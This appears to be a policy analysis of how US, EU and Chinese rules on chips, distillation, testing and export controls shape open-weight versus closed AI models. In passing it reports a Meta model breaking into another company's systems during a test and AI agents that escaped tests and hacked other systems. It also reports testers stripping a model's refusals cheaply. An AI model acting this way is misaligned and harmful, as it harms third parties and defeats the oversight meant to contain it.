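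With published weights, a leading developer can test a follower's model to see how close the follower has come, which it can't do with a secret project. This makes one part of a slowdown easier, because the leader doesn't have to rush ahead of a rival it has only imagined.

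## How governments are shaping which path prevails

Governments decide who can buy chips, which models companies may use and what tests developers must pass. These decisions can make open development easier or harder than closed development, often unintentionally. No major government has told its AI industry to be open or closed.

The United States at first chose not to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict their publication. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control but exempted any model whose weights were public. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the official reason, that the benefits of open release "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also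 exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each more powerful open model would have exempted some additional closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule. In November 2026 it formally removed model weights from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration can still restrict a closed model by other means, as its June order to Anthropic showed, but a developer cannot withhold weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints".

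### Chips and computing

Chips are the obvious chokepoint because nobody can copy them over the internet. The United States has restricted China's access to them since October 2022, but it loosened the rules for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, in January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for these chips. Sellers had to show, among other things, that American customers had enough supply.

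Licensing requirements for chips sent to Chinese companies, even outside China, did not stop a Chinese developer from renting computing power from a foreign data centre that owned the chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap. BIS (2026), the bureau that runs American export controls, describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

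The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 760 chips would take about seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its compute. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years.

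The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a developer might be able to rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites. That would help it serve customers and run small experiments, but not train one large model.

The rule is too new to have shown its effect. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing entirely.

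A delay like that would matter for open-weight AI as a whole. Suppose Moonshot were the only developer of leading open-weight models, and each release arrived 64 days behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Its lag would average about five months if it released a model every six months, and about eight if it released one a year. A developer short of chips would probably also be further behind on release day. Amazon and Mistral could fill some of the gap, since the rule doesn't restrict them.

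Chip controls have no effect on weights already public, and they may encourage developers to publish more. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of compute. A developer without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can publish the weights and let foreign companies run the model on their own chips. Tighter controls could therefore reduce the number of frontier models China has while giving its developers more reason to release them.

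China could escape the controls by making its own chips. CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* considers compute the deciding factor now that Chinese and American models are nearly equal. It notes that Huawei can still make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American suppliers can.

The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to five countries outside the dispute (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), because buyers there might divert them. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exclusion. A Malaysian hosting company may therefore need a licence for chips that Amazon could install in Malaysia without one, which would strengthen the American cloud companies that already host much of the world's AI.

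### Distillation

Chip controls also can't stop a developer from learning from American models. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July.

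They are right about the technique. Meta, for instance, distilled its small Muse Glimmer from its own larger model. The American complaint is that Chinese companies distil other companies' models in breach of the terms of service. According to CEPA, the technology companies that signed the July letter on open weights asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, rather than sweeping restrictions on distillation.

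An advisory leaves closed developers to block accounts themselves, and distillation traffic is hard to spot. A million long answers from Fable 5.2 cost $200,000, which is only $200 per account if spread over a thousand accounts. An ordinary programmer could spend that in a month. Developers can check customers' identities more strictly, hide more of a model's reasoning or reserve their best models for vetted customers, but all of these measures would also make closed models less accessible to honest users. They would lengthen the lag considerably only if distillation is a main reason Chinese models have stayed close, which is still disputed.

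### Barring Chinese models

According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for distillation. Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies campaigned against the idea, and the July letter was part of the same resistance.

Opponents of a ban doubted that it would stop the right people. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argued that legitimate American companies would lose the models while bad actors abroad downloaded them anyway. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that the government would know less about the models, since American researchers could no longer freely test what everyone else was using. It also predicts that start-ups would be hurt most, because many chose open models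 to control what they build.

A ban could also damage the American open-weight industry it was meant to protect. Most of the large American open models released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. If the ban covered adaptations, it would remove many of these American models. If it didn't, a company could evade it by fine-tuning a Chinese model slightly and renaming it.

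MacCarthy also calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea", but he thinks the government should be able to outlaw models that fail a safety test. He replies to Peng that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all within reach of American law. This is a good answer for casual users, especially as the largest models need data-centre hardware, but a weaker one for a criminal group that can rent servers abroad. MacCarthy accepts that foreign jurisdictions are the real difficulty, and proposes working with China on narrow shared dangers such as biological weapons.

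Others object to open weights on economic grounds. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow progress by discouraging investment in frontier models. If a free equivalent appears within months, the developer of a leading model has only those months to earn back its costs. Ball thought that if open weights dominated, the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues in reply that he misunderstands how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed models.

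So far the evidence is against Ball's first claim. Open models stayed within months of the frontier throughout 2026, yet Anthropic reported an operating profit and was planning a stock market listing at a valuation of around $2 trillion. His claim would become more plausible if open models' lag shrank to a few weeks.

A law regulating model weights might also face a challenge in American courts. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

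### Testing before release

MacCarthy thinks the campaign against a ban succeeded too well, because the administration also left open-weight models out of its new testing scheme. The White House presented this scheme to leading developers in August 2026 but did not publish it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) describes the main terms, based on accounts from people familiar with it. Developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The scheme reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though one of Nolan's sources said nobody had clearly defined either condition.

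Leaving open models out of government review could help or hurt them. Their developers face fewer obstacles, which could matter in a close race. If a closed developer waits 30 days for a review and its open rival doesn't, the lag between their releases shrinks by 30 days, almost half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag. But Nolan reports that smaller developers worry customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model.

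Supporters of the exemption often argue that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. That comparison is weak, because a closed developer controls fine-tuning on its own servers and can stop it. A better answer is that testers can examine what an attacker could turn the model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such a test is most valuable just before the weights are released, when the developer can still withhold them.

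MacCarthy's example of Meta is more persuasive. Meta's closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into another company's systems during a test in which it had internet access by mistake. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy thought it made no sense to test that version less thoroughly for the same behaviour.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The pact mentions possible future laws but sets up no regulator. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start". *White House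 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

The Accord applies to companies rather than particular models, so Meta's auditors could presumably examine how it decides to publish weights as well as how it runs its closed models. But most leading open-weight developers are not among the six signatories, including the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, France's Mistral, and Amazon. The Accord therefore covers nearly all of the closed frontier but only a small part of the open one.

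### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open-source models, unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning its abilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale.

| Duty under the AI Act | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
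| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing, incident reports and security | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit commercial use or cap the number of users. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Muse Spark Open, but its licence would probably not qualify because it requires large companies to make a separate agreement.

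The Act's exemption for open models does not cover those that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others based on their capabilities or number of users. Developers that arrive later and use compute more efficiently can stay under this threshold with an open model that matches a closed one far above it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 stayed below the threshold, while Grok 4, with about the same score, used about fifty times that amount of compute. The Commission would have to notice a model like Kimi K2.5 and designate it individually.

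The rules also do little to control what users do with a model after release. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Anthropic's testers removed GLM-5.3's refusals for $4,400, which would buy far less compute than that.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could order a developer to withdraw an open model, but that wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. Its first targets seem likely to be closed developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

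### China's choice

Because Chinese companies supply most of the leading open weights, Beijing has more influence over the future of open models than Washington or Brussels. At an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to use a "historic opportunity" to promote open source. Atlantic Council analysts took the speech as making China's lead in open models explicit state policy. But The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring their public release.

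Cheung and Wang expect these aims to produce a tiered system. Developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive models inside China.

China's draft export controls, proposed on 16 October, fit this forecast. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. They would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

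The exemption protects past releases better than future ones. A new model isn't public until its developer publishes it, so if it contains a listed technology, the developer would presumably need a licence first. Even a simple licence requirement would let the state block a release before it became irreversible. The draft also doesn't cover access through websites, apps and APIs, so a Chinese company could sell foreigners access to a restricted model more easily than it could publish the weights. That would favour closed release even if officials approved most applications.

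Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have expected a forced closure since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, yet open releases continued. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

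Companies may close their models before the state asks them to. An April analysis by ChinaTalk, cited in The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, found that some Chinese developers had begun to withhold their newest weights and concluded that they could not keep giving away models that were so expensive to train. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reported in December 2025 that Baidu had moved the other way, from closed models to publishing some of its flagships. The Strategist expects a mix of open and closed models, since both can serve China's interests.

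### Countries that depend on others' models

Many governments now want "AI sovereignty", which usually means enough control over the AI they use that a foreign company or state can't take it away. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says this was once a niche concern and is now a widely shared priority. The United States has responded by trying to sell more American technology. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US administration rejected global governance of AI and offered its allies "sovereign AI technologies", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In April the administration opened a programme to support exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the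 programme's success might depend on whether it could satisfy this demand for control.

The June order made that harder because customers abroad had just lost two American models overnight. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model within days, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised one as free of export-control risk. This kind of independence can be limited. Rio can run its model without anyone's permission, but the model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, so the next generation depends on a Chinese company.

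Lawfare also compares China's open weights with the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over a network it depended on. The comparison only partly fits open models, because a downloaded model doesn't need its supplier's parts and engineers as a telecoms network does. It works for as long as its owner has chips to run it on, though the country could still lose access to the next model.

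CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats China's October draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights, with consequences for other countries' AI sovereignty. If that shift happened, a country using Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using the model and fine-tune it for its own language and services, but it would fall steadily further behind the frontier. Fine-tuning would only briefly make up for the lack of a newer base model.

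A country could also change supplier. Amazon's Ergo is less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and was almost four months further behind the frontier when it came out. Many public services could tolerate that difference, but a ministry defending its networks against newer models might not. Mistral offers a European alternative, and Switzerland has shown that a public consortium can train a smaller model. But a country that relied on Amazon for future models would depend on Washington's export policy instead of Beijing's.
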